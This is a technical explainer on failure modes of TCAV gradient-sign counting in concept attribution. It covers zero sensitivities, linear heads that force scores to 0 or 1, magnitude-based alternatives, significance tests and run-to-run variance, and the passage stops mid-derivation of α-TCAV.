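# Failure modes of gradient-sign counting in concept attribution scores

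## How does counting gradient signs turn into a concept score?

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) is a method for checking whether a human concept, such as stripes, pushes a trained neural network towards a class, such as zebra. The result is one number between 0 and 1. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced the method in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), mainly for image classifiers. At the time, people usually explained such classifiers with saliency maps, which mark each pixel of a picture by how strongly the output responds to it. Each map covers only one picture, so someone who wants to know about zebras in general has to look through many maps and form an impression, and cannot test a concept of their own choosing.

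With TCAV, the analyst supplies example pictures of a concept. The concept does not have to be one of the network's classes, and the network needs no retraining. Kim and colleagues ran the method on two image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3, and found that red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras. They also found that "female" mattered for aprons, although neither network had gender among its labels. Such results explain much of the method's appeal. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) describes TCAV as the foundation for much of the later work on concept-based explanation.

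### Layers, activations, logits and gradients

A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and computes a new one. The list that a layer produces for a particular input is called the activation. In an image network, the activation starts out as a grid with a width, a height and a number of channels. TCAV flattens this grid into a single list, so a layer of 14 by 14 positions with 512 channels gives 100,352 numbers. We can think of the activation as a point in a space with that many dimensions. The network ends by computing one raw score per class, called a logit, and a last step turns the logits into probabilities.

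TCAV splits the network into two parts at a chosen layer. The first part, $f$, maps an input $x$ to its activation $f(x)$. The second part, $h_k$, maps that activation to the logit of class $k$.

The gradient of $h_k$ at an activation has one entry for each number in the activation. Each entry is the rate at which the logit changes when that number increases and the others stay fixed. The gradient points in the direction in which the logit increases fastest. In most networks that direction differs from one input to the next, so TCAV computes the gradient separately for every image of the class.

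### From example pictures to a score

The analyst begins with two sets of pictures, one showing the concept (striped fabrics and walls, for example) and one drawn at random. The sets can be small, and random pictures are easy to get. Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept when they studied the class "dumbbell". According to Wenkmann and Garreau, the average concept in Broden, a widely used labelled collection, has about 50.

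The analyst then runs both sets through the network up to the chosen layer and fits a linear classifier to tell the two groups of activations apart. The classifier multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant. It labels the activation "concept" if the total is positive and "random" if it is negative. The activations where the total is zero form a flat boundary, and the vector of weights is perpendicular to it, pointing to the concept's side. The concept vector $v$ is this vector (the boundary's "normal") scaled to length one.

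The original code fits a linear support vector machine by default. Logistic regression is also common, and some later methods skip the classifier and subtract the average random activation from the average concept activation. The classifier rarely separates concept activations from random ones perfectly. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) gives 80 to 95% as the typical accuracy.

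The concept vector points away from whatever is in the random set, so the choice of that set changes what the score means. To distinguish stripes from other textures, Kim and colleagues replaced the random pictures with pictures of dots and meshes, which produced a vector that points from those textures towards stripes.

Next comes the gradient. For each input $x$ of the class, the concept sensitivity is the rate at which the class logit changes as the activation moves along the concept vector:

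$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_k(f(x) + \epsilon v) - h_k(f(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v$$

The right-hand side is a dot product, which multiplies the gradient and the concept vector entry by entry and adds up the results. For example, in a layer with only three numbers, if the gradient at a zebra picture is (2, −1, 0.5) and the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8, 0), the concept sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8 + 0 = 0.4. Moving the activation by 0.1 towards stripes would raise the zebra logit by about 0.04. The sensitivity is positive when the angle between the gradient and the concept vector is under 90 degrees and negative when it is over.

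The last step is the count. With $X_k$ standing for the inputs that carry the label $k$, the sign-count score is

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

Suppose there are ten zebra pictures, with these (invented) concept sensitivities for stripes:

0.4, 2.1, 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.05, 0.02, −0.01, −0.6, −1.3

The directional derivative is above zero for seven of the ten pictures, so the score is 0.7. For those seven, a small step towards stripes would raise the zebra logit.

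A score near 1 is usually taken to mean that the concept pushes towards the class, a score near 0 that it pushes away, and a score of 0.5 that it has no consistent influence. However, *$\alpha$-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) points out that because the formula uses a strict inequality, a sensitivity of exactly zero counts the same as a negative one. A concept that made no difference to the logit anywhere would therefore score 0, the same as a concept that always counts against the class, rather than the neutral 0.5.

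The code can also differentiate a different quantity from the one in the formula. A forum post, *Gradient of activation arrays*, quotes a version of the TCAV code in which the gradient points towards lower class *probability*. That version counts negative dot products as positive influence, so the two sign reversals cancel. Using the probability instead of the logit does make a difference, though usually a small one. A step can raise the zebra logit and still lower the probability of zebra if it raises the horse logit by more.

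### The significance test

Any two sets of pictures, even random ones, will yield a concept vector and a score, and you can't tell from the score alone that the "concept" was meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the vector many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random examples, and compute a sign-count score for each refit. A meaningful concept should give similar scores across refits.

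They then apply a two-sided t-test, which compares the distance between the average score and 0.5 with the spread of the scores. If the test rejects an average of 0.5, they treat the concept as significantly related to the class. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses, set at two. In their GoogLeNet experiments, the test ruled out a high score for "dotted" in the zebra class at one layer.

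The published code uses a different test. Its plotting function, `plot_results()`, runs a two-sample t-test between the real concept's scores and those of random concepts, instead of comparing the real concept's scores with 0.5. Random concepts are concept vectors fitted to random pictures on both sides. The default p-value threshold is 0.05, without the correction. A concept that fails the test gets an asterisk in place of its bar.

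Nicolson and colleagues follow the code's approach with some changes. They use 30 concept vectors per concept, Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to differ in spread, and a stricter threshold of 0.01. They treat the average score of the random vectors as the true neutral point and report that it is often very close to 0.5. When it is, the published test and the coded test compare the concept's scores with nearly the same value, but they can still disagree because the coded test also accounts for the spread of the random scores.

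Captum, an interpretability library for PyTorch, uses another variant in its tutorial on film reviews. The tutorial trains classifiers to separate "positive adjectives" from each of five sets of random lines of poetry, then runs a two-sample test between the concept's scores and the poetry's. But each pair of scores comes from one classifier, so the poetry's vector is the concept's vector reversed, and the two scores should add up to 1, as they do in the library's example output (0.58 and 0.42). Comparing the two sets of scores therefore amounts to testing the concept's scores against 0.5 again.

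So "statistically significant" can mean several things in papers that use TCAV, and the number of refits varies even more. Li's textbook chapter on the method, *07.3 concepts*, uses ten random sets for the zebra example, while the Captum tutorial uses five. None of these tests measures how strong a concept's influence is. With 500 refits and a standard deviation of 0.1, an average score of 0.52 would easily pass as significant.

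### Why count signs at all?

The count keeps only the sign of each sensitivity and discards its size, so in the zebra example 2.1 and 0.02 contribute equally. Kim and colleagues wrote that "one could also use a different metric" that takes size into account, but said they chose the count because it is easy to interpret across a whole class. That is a fair reason, since their intended audience included doctors and other people with no training in machine learning. These readers can understand "seven zebras in ten" without the explanation they would need for "an average directional derivative of 0.206."

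A second reason to count signs, which they do not state, is that a concept sensitivity has no natural scale. If you double every number that one layer produces and halve the weights that the next layer applies to them, the network's predictions stay the same, but every gradient at that layer halves, and so does every concept sensitivity. A value of 0.4 at one layer therefore can't be compared with a value of 0.4 at another layer or in another network. This rescaling doesn't change the signs, so the score stays at 0.7. Counting signs also keeps a few images with very large gradients from dominating the result for the class.

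Researchers who use the magnitudes have to account for their scale. *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark for how real-world concepts affect language models, uses the raw concept sensitivity instead of the count, citing Kim and colleagues' remark in support. The benchmark's correct answers are differences between probabilities, but the sensitivities come from logits, so it applies a tanh function to the sensitivities to bring them into a comparable range.

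Captum returns a magnitude score alongside the sign count, but its documentation and code define the score differently. The documentation defines it as the sum of the positive sensitivities divided by the sum of all absolute values, which for the ten zebras is 3.97 / 5.88, or 0.68. The code computes a plain average of the sensitivities, which is 0.21. Like the count, the documented version has no units and stays between 0 and 1, while the average has neither property. Anyone reporting Captum's magnitude score should probably check which version they have.

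### Encoded, influential, or responsible?

Much confusion about TCAV comes from treating three questions as one: whether the network encodes a concept, whether a small step towards the concept would raise the output, and how much the concept contributed to the output the network gave. Schnoor et al. and Nicolson et al. both separate encoding from use, but "use" still covers the last two questions.

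A toy network shows the differences. Its chosen layer produces two numbers, $s$ for the amount of stripes in a picture and $g$ for the amount of grassland, and the concept vector for stripes points straight along $s$.

Suppose first that the zebra logit is $3g$. The network encodes stripes perfectly, and a linear classifier on the activations would detect them every time. But stripes have no effect on the logit, so the concept sensitivity is zero for every picture. The classifier's accuracy is therefore evidence only about encoding. Kim and colleagues use it to estimate at which layers a network has learned a concept. They found that colours were easy to separate throughout the network, while accuracy for objects and people improved in the later layers.

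Now let the zebra logit be $2s + 3g$. The concept sensitivity is 2 for every picture, so a step towards stripes always raises the logit and the sign-count score is 1. Suppose one zebra picture is a close-up with $s = 3$, and another was taken from so far away that the stripes have blurred into grey, with $s = 0$. Stripes add 6 to the logit in the close-up and nothing in the distant shot, but both pictures count equally towards the score.

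A score of 0.8 means that in 80% of the zebra pictures, the logit would rise if the activation moved slightly towards stripes. The standard wording suggests that the concept has already had an effect in those pictures. Kim and colleagues describe the score as the fraction of inputs whose activation "was positively influenced by" the concept, and Li explains a score of 0.8 as meaning that the concept positively influences 80% of the zebra predictions.

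A concept's contribution is measured against a baseline that represents the concept's absence. The contribution of 6 for the close-up assumed a baseline of $s = 0$. If the baseline were an average picture with $s = 1$, the stripes in the close-up would contribute 4, and their absence from the distant shot would contribute −2. TCAV's formulas have no baseline. *Best of both worlds* (2021) adds one by combining TCAV with integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual input.

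## What is lost when the size of each gradient is ignored?

Suppose an analyst tests two concepts on the same 100 images of a class, at the same layer. Concept A has a concept sensitivity of +0.01 on 90 of the images and −2 on the other 10. Concept B has +2 on 60 images and −0.01 on the other 40. The sign-count scores are 0.90 for A and 0.60 for B, so A looks more important. The average sensitivities reverse the order:

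$$\text{A: } \frac{90 \times 0.01 - 10 \times 2}{100} \approx -0.19 \qquad\qquad \text{B: } \frac{60 \times 2 - 40 \times 0.01}{100} \approx 1.20$$

Moving every activation by 0.1 towards A would raise the class logit by about 0.001 in 90 images and lower it by about 0.2 in the other 10. The same step towards B would raise it by about 0.2 in 60 images and lower it by about 0.001 in 40. By most definitions of "important", B is much more important than A. The step towards A would lower the logit on average, despite A's score of 0.90.

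The count accurately gives the share of images in which a small step would raise the logit, and the average accurately gives the mean rate of change. But people use the count to judge the size of the effect, which it doesn't measure. Kim and colleagues present TCAV as a way to measure "the degree to which a user-defined concept is important", and Wenkmann and Garreau describe a low score as a "strong negative effect". A concept with a sensitivity of −0.01 on 95 images out of 100 would score at most 0.05, even though an effect of that size is not strong.

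The significance test doesn't measure strength either. A score is above 0.5 when more than half the sensitivities are positive, which makes the median sensitivity positive too. Comparing a score with 0.5 therefore checks the sign of the median. Concepts A and B could both pass, although their medians are +0.01 and +2.

### A zero counts as a vote against

The count treats a sensitivity of exactly zero the same as a negative sensitivity, so a score of 0 can mean either that the concept lowers the class's logit or that the logit does not respond to it. Exact zeros are rare when the gradient has thousands of non-zero entries, but they can occur in the many networks that use rectified linear units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. If every such unit between the chosen layer and the logit has a negative input, the gradient is exactly zero, and so is the sensitivity to every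 concept.

Sensitivities of exactly zero cause a problem when importance is measured by the score's distance from the neutral value. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) expect a score of 0.5 from a model that is insensitive to a concept, and they report |TCAV − 0.5| as the departure from insensitivity. That works if small errors scatter the sensitivities evenly around zero. But if the sensitivities are all exactly zero, the score is 0 and the reported distance is 0.5, the largest possible value. The same problem affects the documentation for *torch_concepts.nn.functional.tcav_score* in PyTorch Concepts, a current software library, which defines the score as the fraction of inputs with positive sensitivity and describes scores far from 0.5 as a sign of relevance.

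Scoring the reversed concept vector as well takes little compute and shows what share of the sensitivities are zero. Reversing the vector swaps the positive and negative sensitivities but leaves the zeros unchanged, so the two scores add up to 1 minus the share of zeros. For example, a concept with 30 positive sensitivities and 70 zeros scores 0.30, which looks like opposition even though the concept doesn't lower the logit for any image. The reversed vector scores 0, so the two scores add up to 0.30, and the remaining 0.70 is the share of images with no response.

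Another remedy is to count each zero as 1/2, which would raise that score to 0.65. Schnoor and colleagues' version of the score also counts an input with zero gradient as 1/2. This puts "no response" at the neutral value, but 100 zeros would still get the same score as 50 positives and 50 negatives, so reporting the share of zeros next to the score seems better.

### A linear head leaves only 0 or 1

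The count discards the most at the end of a network. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, prove that under a linear head the sign-count score has only two possible values. Write the logit as a weighted sum of the activation $a$ plus a constant:

$$h_k(a) = w_k \cdot a + b_k$$

Raising one entry of $a$ by 1 raises the logit by that entry's weight, whatever the other entries are. The gradient is therefore $w_k$ at every activation, and the concept sensitivity is

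$$S(x) = w_k \cdot v$$

The input $x$ does not appear on the right-hand side. Every image of the class has the same sensitivity, so either all of them pass the test $S(x) > 0$ or none do:

$$\text{TCAV} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w_k \cdot v > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Dot products of 0.001 and 10 both give a score of 1, while a dot product of −0.001 gives a score of 0.

The size of a concept sensitivity, which sign counting discards, is especially useful under a linear head. There the logit changes at a constant rate along the concept vector, so moving the activation any distance $d$ along the vector changes the logit by exactly $d \times (w_k \cdot v)$. Elsewhere in a network, the sensitivity describes only the effect of a small step.

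The score also doesn't depend on the images of the class. At such a layer, Aslam and colleagues therefore save time by computing one dot product instead of running every image forwards and backwards through the network. But a score of 1 for zebras at this layer is no evidence of consistency across zebra pictures, because pictures of teapots would give the same score for the zebra logit.

This case is common. ResNet, Inception and DenseNet, three widely used families of image networks, end by averaging each channel over all positions and passing the averages to a linear head, a fully connected layer that computes the logits as weighted sums. Some networks place dropout before this layer, but the head is still linear after training because dropout randomly switches off units only during training. Averaging is itself a weighted sum, so the proof also covers the activations just before it, as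 long as no non-linear operation comes between them and the averaging.

Language models can also have layers where the score can only be 0 or 1. The classification head of RoBERTa, a text model, contains a non-linear step, so the theorem doesn't hold for the whole head. But Aslam and colleagues take their activations from after the non-linear step, where only a weighted sum remains. Almost every classifier computes its logits with such a sum, and so has at least one layer where the score is limited to 0 or 1.

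Averaging scores over refitted concept vectors can make all-or-nothing results look neutral. Aslam and colleagues trained networks to sort photographs of celebrities into blonde and non-blonde, then tested the concept "necktie" for the non-blonde class. About 99.35% of the blonde people in the data wear no necktie, so a network could learn to treat neckties as a sign of non-blonde hair. With 30 concept vectors from support vector machines, the scores at the last block of Inception v3 averaged 0.533, with a standard deviation of 0.507. The theorem allows only scores of 0 and 1 at that layer, and sixteen 1s and fourteen 0s give this average and standard deviation. The summary therefore resembles that of a neutral concept with noisy scores, although none of the 30 vectors gave a neutral score.

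The last block of ResNet-50 scored 0.967 ± 0.183, which matches 29 ones and a single zero. DenseNet-121 has one more non-linear step before the averaging, and its scores of 0.452 ± 0.340 vary too little to be all zeros and ones. The vectors caused part of the problem in Inception, since fitting them another way gave a score of 1 every time.

Martin (2019) found the same effect in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a Cambridge master's dissertation. Martin tested "striped" on 150 zebra images at the last block of Inception v3. The score stayed the same when Martin replaced the zebras with 150 images of pure noise, and also when Martin kept the zebras but swapped the striped vector for a dotted one. Yet the sensitivities had very different distributions in each comparison. They could vary between images because Martin differentiated the class probability, which is not a linear function of the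 activation even when the logit is. The linear head probably explains why the count did not change when noise replaced the zebras.

### What the count gets right

The average is still not a better score in general, because the count is unaffected by rescaling and resistant to outliers. Adding one image with a sensitivity of −200 to concept B lowers the average from 1.20 to −0.80, but lowers the count only from 0.60 to 0.59.

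Counting signs also makes classes easier to compare. A network may spread its zebra logits over a wider range than its horse logits, which tends to make zebra sensitivities larger for every concept. Sign counting ignores this difference in scale, so a score of 0.9 means that nine images in ten respond positively, whichever the class. However, the score measures only how common positive responses are, so two classes can both score 0.9 for stripes even when one responds a thousand times more strongly.

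Sign counts don't depend on units, but they can change when the predictions don't, which the usual defence leaves out. A classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its logits, so adding the same amount to every logit changes no prediction, but it can change the signs of the gradients. For example, in a network with a linear head and two classes, the gradient's dot product with the stripes vector could be 0.001 for zebra and 10 for horse. The zebra score is then 1, although a step towards stripes makes "horse" far more likely. Subtracting from both classes' weights a vector whose dot product with the stripes vector is 5 changes the two products to −4.999 and 5. Every probability stays the same, but the zebra score drops to 0. A trained network may never drift this far, but the example shows that the sign of a logit's gradient doesn't always reflect the predictions. Differentiating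 the gap between two logits would avoid the problem, but it would require a separate score for each pair of classes.

### Thresholds, averages and shares

Martin's own repair keeps the count but raises the bar. It counts only the sensitivities above a threshold $\lambda$:

$$\text{TCAV}_\lambda = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > \lambda\}|}{|X_k|}$$

In the zebra experiment, a threshold of 0.05 removed nearly all the votes from the noise images and none of the useful votes. Martin suggests setting the threshold systematically by fitting 20 random concept vectors, collecting their sensitivities on 150 zebra images, and adding two standard deviations to the average of those 3,000 values.

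With a threshold of $\lambda = 0.05$, concept A scores 0 and concept B scores 0.60, which is a sensible order. But the threshold has units, so every network, and really every layer, needs its own. The neutral value also moves from 0.5 to near 0. Martin wants meaningless concepts to score below 0.1, so a score of 0.3 would count as evidence that a concept matters. A low score no longer distinguishes weak concepts from negative ones, and A's score no longer reflects its ten strongly negative images.

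The most direct alternative is the mean sensitivity:

$$\bar{S} = \frac{1}{|X_k|} \sum_{x \in X_k} S(x)$$

Under a linear head, the mean directional derivative equals $w_k \cdot v$, whose size the count discards. But the mean has weaknesses that the count avoids. Rescaling the activations or the logits changes it, and a few images can dominate it, as when ten images out of 100 determine the sign for concept A. Positive and negative values also cancel. A concept with derivatives of +2 on 50 images and −2 on the other 50 has a mean of zero, the same as a concept that has no effect. The count gives 0.5 for the first and 0 for the second, so neither summary describes both correctly. Averaging the absolute values would reveal the strong response but lose its direction.

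*CEBaB* applies a tanh function to sensitivities, which reduces the effect of outliers by squeezing every value into the range from −1 to 1. With tanh, the extra image at −200 would lower concept B's average only from 0.57 to 0.56. However, how much tanh flattens the other values depends on the same arbitrary units.

The plain mean that Captum's code returns as "magnitude" also depends on the length of the classifier's weight vector, because the code multiplies the gradients by the raw weights without first scaling the weights to length one. A support vector machine produces shorter weight vectors for concepts it separates by a wider margin, so a concept that the layer separates cleanly can get a smaller magnitude than one it barely separates. The length does not affect the sign count. Anyone comparing magnitudes between concepts should first divide each by the length of its weight vector.

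The documented version, the positive share of the total absolute sensitivity, behaves quite differently:

$$M = \frac{\sum_x \max(S(x), 0)}{\sum_x |S(x)|}$$

The example output in Captum's documentation fits this formula and not the code, because a concept and its opposite get 0.66 and 0.34, which add up to 1. Two plain means would be negatives of each other and add up to 0. The share ranks A and B sensibly, at 0.04 and 0.997, but a few large values can still dominate it. Under a linear head, where all sensitivities have the same sign, the share is always 0 or 1, just like the count, or undefined (0/0) if the sensitivities are all zero.

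### The bidirectional relevance score

Medical researchers had a particular reason to want more than a count, because many of the concepts doctors use are measurements, such as the area of a cell nucleus, rather than features that are present or absent. *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology* (Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller, 2019) therefore replaced the classifier with a linear regression that predicts the measurement from the activation. The regression concept vector points in the direction in which the predicted measurement rises fastest. The concept sensitivity is still the dot product of the gradient and this vector.

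To summarise the sensitivities over a class, they use a bidirectional relevance score, Br:

$$Br = R^2 \times \frac{\hat{\mu}}{\hat{\sigma}}$$

Here $\hat{\mu}$ and $\hat{\sigma}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the sensitivity across images. $R^2$ measures how well the regression predicts the measurement on new examples, with 1 for a perfect fit. The score is positive if the concept raises the output on average and negative if it lowers it, and it is large when the sensitivities lie close together. After computing Br for several concepts, the analyst divides all the scores by the largest absolute value so they lie between −1 and 1.

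*Concept attribution* (Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues, 2020) compared Br with the sign count on a network that detects tumours in breast tissue. The concepts were the area of the nuclei and three measures of their texture.

| | Area | Contrast | Angular second moment | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-count score | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Br | 0.10 | 0.27 | −0.53 | −1 |

The two scores disagree about the direction for area. Only 34% of the sensitivities are positive, so the usual reading is that larger nuclei count against "tumour". But Br is positive, so the mean sensitivity must be positive too, which means that a minority of large positive values outweighs the rest. This is the same kind of reversal as in the invented example, but in a medical network. Pathologists' grading criteria treat abnormal nuclei as evidence of cancer, which fits the positive Br better but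 doesn't prove that the network works this way.

Br doesn't measure strength either, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale. Sensitivities of around 10 with a standard deviation of 1 give the same ratio as sensitivities of around 0.001 with a standard deviation of 0.0001. Two more invented concepts, C and D, illustrate the consequences. C's sensitivities average +0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.001, while D's are +2 on half the images and −2 on the other half.

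| Concept | Sign count | Mean | Positive share | Mean ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | −0.19 | 0.04 | −0.32 |
| B | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.997 | 1.21 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 20 |
| D | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

C has a tiny effect that is nearly the same everywhere, yet it is far ahead of B in the last column. The final rescaling makes this worse. If all the concepts have the same $R^2$ and the analyst tests only A and B, B gets a Br of 1. Adding C to the set lowers B's Br to 0.06, though neither B nor the network has changed. Scores from two papers that tested different sets of concepts are therefore not comparable.

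The factor $R^2$ causes a separate problem because it measures how well the layer encodes the concept, not whether the output depends on it. A well-encoded concept with a modest ratio can get the same Br as a poorly encoded one with a large ratio. On new examples, $R^2$ can be negative, which would reverse the sign of the score. Graziani and colleagues left out the concepts that the tumour network encoded poorly, and other users of Br should do the same.

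Br fails when the head is linear. If the sensitivities are derivatives of the logit, they are all equal, so their standard deviation is zero and the score is infinite. If they are derivatives of the probability in a network with a single logistic output, as is usual for two classes, each one is $p(1-p)(w \cdot v)$, where $p$ is the network's probability for that image. The size of $w \cdot v$ scales the mean and the standard deviation equally, so it cancels in their ratio. The ratio is then the same for every concept apart from its sign, and Br ranks concepts only by how well the layer encodes them.

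Something close to this seems to have happened when Graziani and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer to tell handwritten ones from zeros. For area, eccentricity (how far a shape departs from a circle) and perimeter, Br was −1, 0.92 and −0.92. The values of $R^2$ alone, rescaled in the same way, would give sizes of 1, 0.96 and 0.96. The sign counts were 0, 1 and 0, the all-or-nothing pattern of a linear head. A score of 0 is as far from the neutral value as a score of 1, although Graziani and colleagues concluded that the count had identified only eccentricity as relevant. Both methods found the same three directions without measuring how strongly the network responded to them.

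## Why do scores change between runs, and does smoothing the count help?

Two TCAV runs on the same network, concept pictures and class can give different scores because each run trains the classifier to separate the concept pictures from a new batch of random ones. A new batch gives a slightly different concept vector, which changes the sign of some sensitivities. Wenkmann and Garreau describe a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another. An analyst would read the first score as evidence that the concept supports the class, and the second as evidence that it has no consistent influence.

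Using more random pictures makes the concept vector vary less between runs. Wenkmann and Garreau keep the concept pictures fixed and study how the sum of the variances of the vector's entries changes as the number of random pictures, $N$, increases. The argument is simplest when the vector is the average concept activation minus the average random activation. The concept average is the same in every run, so only the random average varies. An average of $N$ independent draws has $1/N$ of the variance of a single draw, so using ten times as many random pictures cuts the vector's variance to a tenth. Wenkmann and Garreau prove the same rate for logistic regression under some conditions, mainly that the fitted vector converges to a fixed limit as $N$ grows.

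The gradient at an input doesn't depend on the random pictures, so each concept sensitivity is a weighted sum of the vector's entries with fixed weights, and its variance also falls as $1/N$. The variance of the score often doesn't fall at this rate.

### Inputs that keep flipping

Wenkmann and Garreau measured this on four kinds of data: photographs, census records, film reviews, and images paired with text. For values of $N$ from 10 to 300, they fitted 50 concept vectors, each to a fresh sample of random examples, and computed the variance across the 50. They repeated the procedure ten times. In most settings, the variance of the score levelled off while the vector kept improving.

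They summarise many of their results with a curve of the form $a/N + b$, where $b$ is the variance that would remain with unlimited random examples. Three of these curves give the following standard deviations for the score of a single run:

| Network and concept | $N = 10$ | $N = 300$ | $N = 300$, if variance fell as $1/N$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (photographs), textures | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
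| BERT (film reviews), types of adjective | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Income predictor (census records), "male" | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.09 |

On a scale from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 0.04 is tolerable for most purposes, but if it is 0.32, an analyst can learn almost nothing from a single run.

Wenkmann and Garreau attribute the plateau to borderline inputs, whose concept sensitivity is at or near zero. Even as the error in the concept vector shrinks, it can still flip the sign of sensitivities smaller than the error. They offer this as an intuition, and it helps to distinguish inputs whose sensitivity is exactly zero from those whose sensitivity is only close to zero.

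Let $\mu$ be the sensitivity that an input would have with unlimited random examples, and let the estimate from $N$ examples follow a bell curve around $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2/N$. The probability that the estimate has the wrong sign is

$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{\sqrt{N}\,|\mu|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $t$. Take an input with $|\mu|/\sigma = 0.01$. With 100 random examples the flip probability is $\Phi(-0.1)$, or 46%, which is close to a coin toss. With 10,000 it is $\Phi(-1)$, or 16%. With 1,000,000 it is $\Phi(-10)$, which is less than one in a billion trillion. An input at exactly $\mu = 0$ has a positive estimate half the time at every $N$.

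So only inputs at exactly zero can keep the variance from eventually falling as $N$ grows. The experiments can't distinguish these inputs from ones near zero, because the flip probability of the near-zero input only drops from 49% to 43% between $N = 10$ and $N = 300$. A plateau over that range may be the start of a very slow decline.

An exact zero of this kind requires a non-zero gradient that is exactly perpendicular to the vector's limit. An input whose gradient is zero does not qualify, because its sensitivity is zero for every concept vector and it counts as a "no" in every run. Exact perpendicularity would be very unlikely by coincidence in a layer with thousands of dimensions, but it can happen when the network does not use the concept. In the toy network whose zebra logit was $3g$, the stripes vector should point straight along $s$. In any finite sample, though, the striped pictures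 will contain slightly more or slightly less grassland than the random ones, so the fitted vector tilts a little towards or away from $g$. The sensitivity is three times that tilt, so its sign depends on chance.

The tilt is also the same for every zebra picture, so all the signs flip together and the score jumps between 0 and 1. In real networks the gradients differ between inputs, but all inputs share one concept vector, so their errors are usually correlated. Suppose 20 of 100 images are borderline. If they flipped independently, they would add a standard deviation of about 0.02 to the score. If they all flip together, the added standard deviation is 0.10, and testing more images of the class doesn't reduce it. The plateau for the income predictor is as high as it would be if 63% of the inputs flipped together.

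Borderline inputs probably don't explain the whole plateau, because some of the vectors had not converged either. For logistic regression at the ResNet layer in the table, the fitted variance of the vector is $7.71/N + 0.0999$, so at $N = 300$ the constant term makes up about 80% of it. The fitting method also matters, since at the BERT layer in the table a simple difference of averages removes almost all of the plateau for both the vector and the score.

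### A small p-value is not a stable score

Kim and colleagues proposed their significance test to catch meaningless concept vectors, and it is tempting to treat a small p-value as proof that a score is reliable. Suppose that 500 runs give an average score of 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error of the average is

$$\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{500}} \approx 0.009$$

so the average lies about 3.4 standard errors above 0.5. The two-sided p-value is below 0.001, and the concept passes easily, even with the threshold halved from 0.05 to 0.025 for two hypotheses. Yet the average is only 0.03 above the neutral value, and if the scores follow a bell curve, 44% of the individual runs fall *below* 0.5.

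Whether a concept's score is significant also depends on the number of runs. With 30 runs, the same average and standard deviation give a p-value of about 0.4. The null hypothesis is that the long-run average is exactly 0.5, and there is little reason to expect that of any concept, so nearly every concept becomes significant with enough runs.

In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) ran the t-test on colours for the class "apron" and textures for "great white shark", pairs that looked unrelated, in GoogLeNet. Every concept came out significant at every layer they tested. They recommend a permutation test instead. The analyst shuffles the labels "concept" and "not concept" among the example pictures, fits vectors to the shuffled sets, and checks how often these meaningless vectors score at least as far from 0.5 as the real one. More shuffles make the p-value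 more precise without pushing it towards zero the way extra runs do in a t-test.

For the shark textures, the permutation test cut TCAV's rate of positives from 100% to a still-high 60%, before any correction for multiple testing. The comparison is small, however, as the percentages are consistent with just 15 tests (three textures at five layers). Pfau and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether GoogLeNet ignores texture when it recognises sharks, so some of the "false" positives may be true. The arithmetic above is enough to make the case against the t-test without these numbers.

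### From a step to a slope

Averaging over many runs treats the symptom. Schnoor and colleagues change the count itself. In the usual score, a sensitivity just above zero adds a full vote and one just below adds nothing. Their α-TCAV replaces this step with a smooth curve:

$$\text{TCAV}_\alpha = \frac{1}{|X_k|} \sum_{x \in X_k} \Phi(\alpha\, S(x))$$

A sensitivity of zero now contributes 1/2, and sensitivities far from zero contribute almost 0 or almost 1. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how steep the curve is. As $\alpha$ grows, the formula approaches the plain count, except that exact zeros still contribute 1/2. As $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero, every input's contribution approaches 1/2.

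They choose $\alpha$ using the bell-curve model from the flip calculation, but $N$ now includes the concept pictures as well as the random ones. For one fixed input, the estimated sensitivity $S$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2/N$. Under this model, the plain vote is 1 with probability $p = \Phi(\sqrt{N}\mu/\sigma)$ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is $p(1-p)$.

Their preferred choice makes each vote a probability. Suppose the analyst has no prior opinion about $\mu$, which in Bayesian terms is a flat prior. After observing $S$, the analyst's beliefs about $\mu$ form a bell curve centred on $S$ with variance $\sigma^2/N$, and the share of that curve above zero is

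$$P(\mu > 0 \mid S) = \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\,S}{\sigma}\right)$$

Setting $\alpha^\dagger = \sqrt{N}/\sigma$ therefore turns the smooth vote into the probability that the input's true sensitivity is positive. This is the calibrated $\alpha$.

The other choice imitates the averaging of runs. Schnoor and colleagues use the name Multi-TCAV for the procedure of splitting the $N$ example pictures into $s$ equal batches, fitting a vector to each, and averaging the $s$ plain scores. A batch has only $N/s$ pictures, so each of its votes comes up 1 with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{N/s}\,\mu/\sigma)$. The average smooth vote is

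$$\Phi\left(\frac{\alpha\mu}{\sqrt{1 + \alpha^2\sigma^2/N}}\right)$$

The two are equal when

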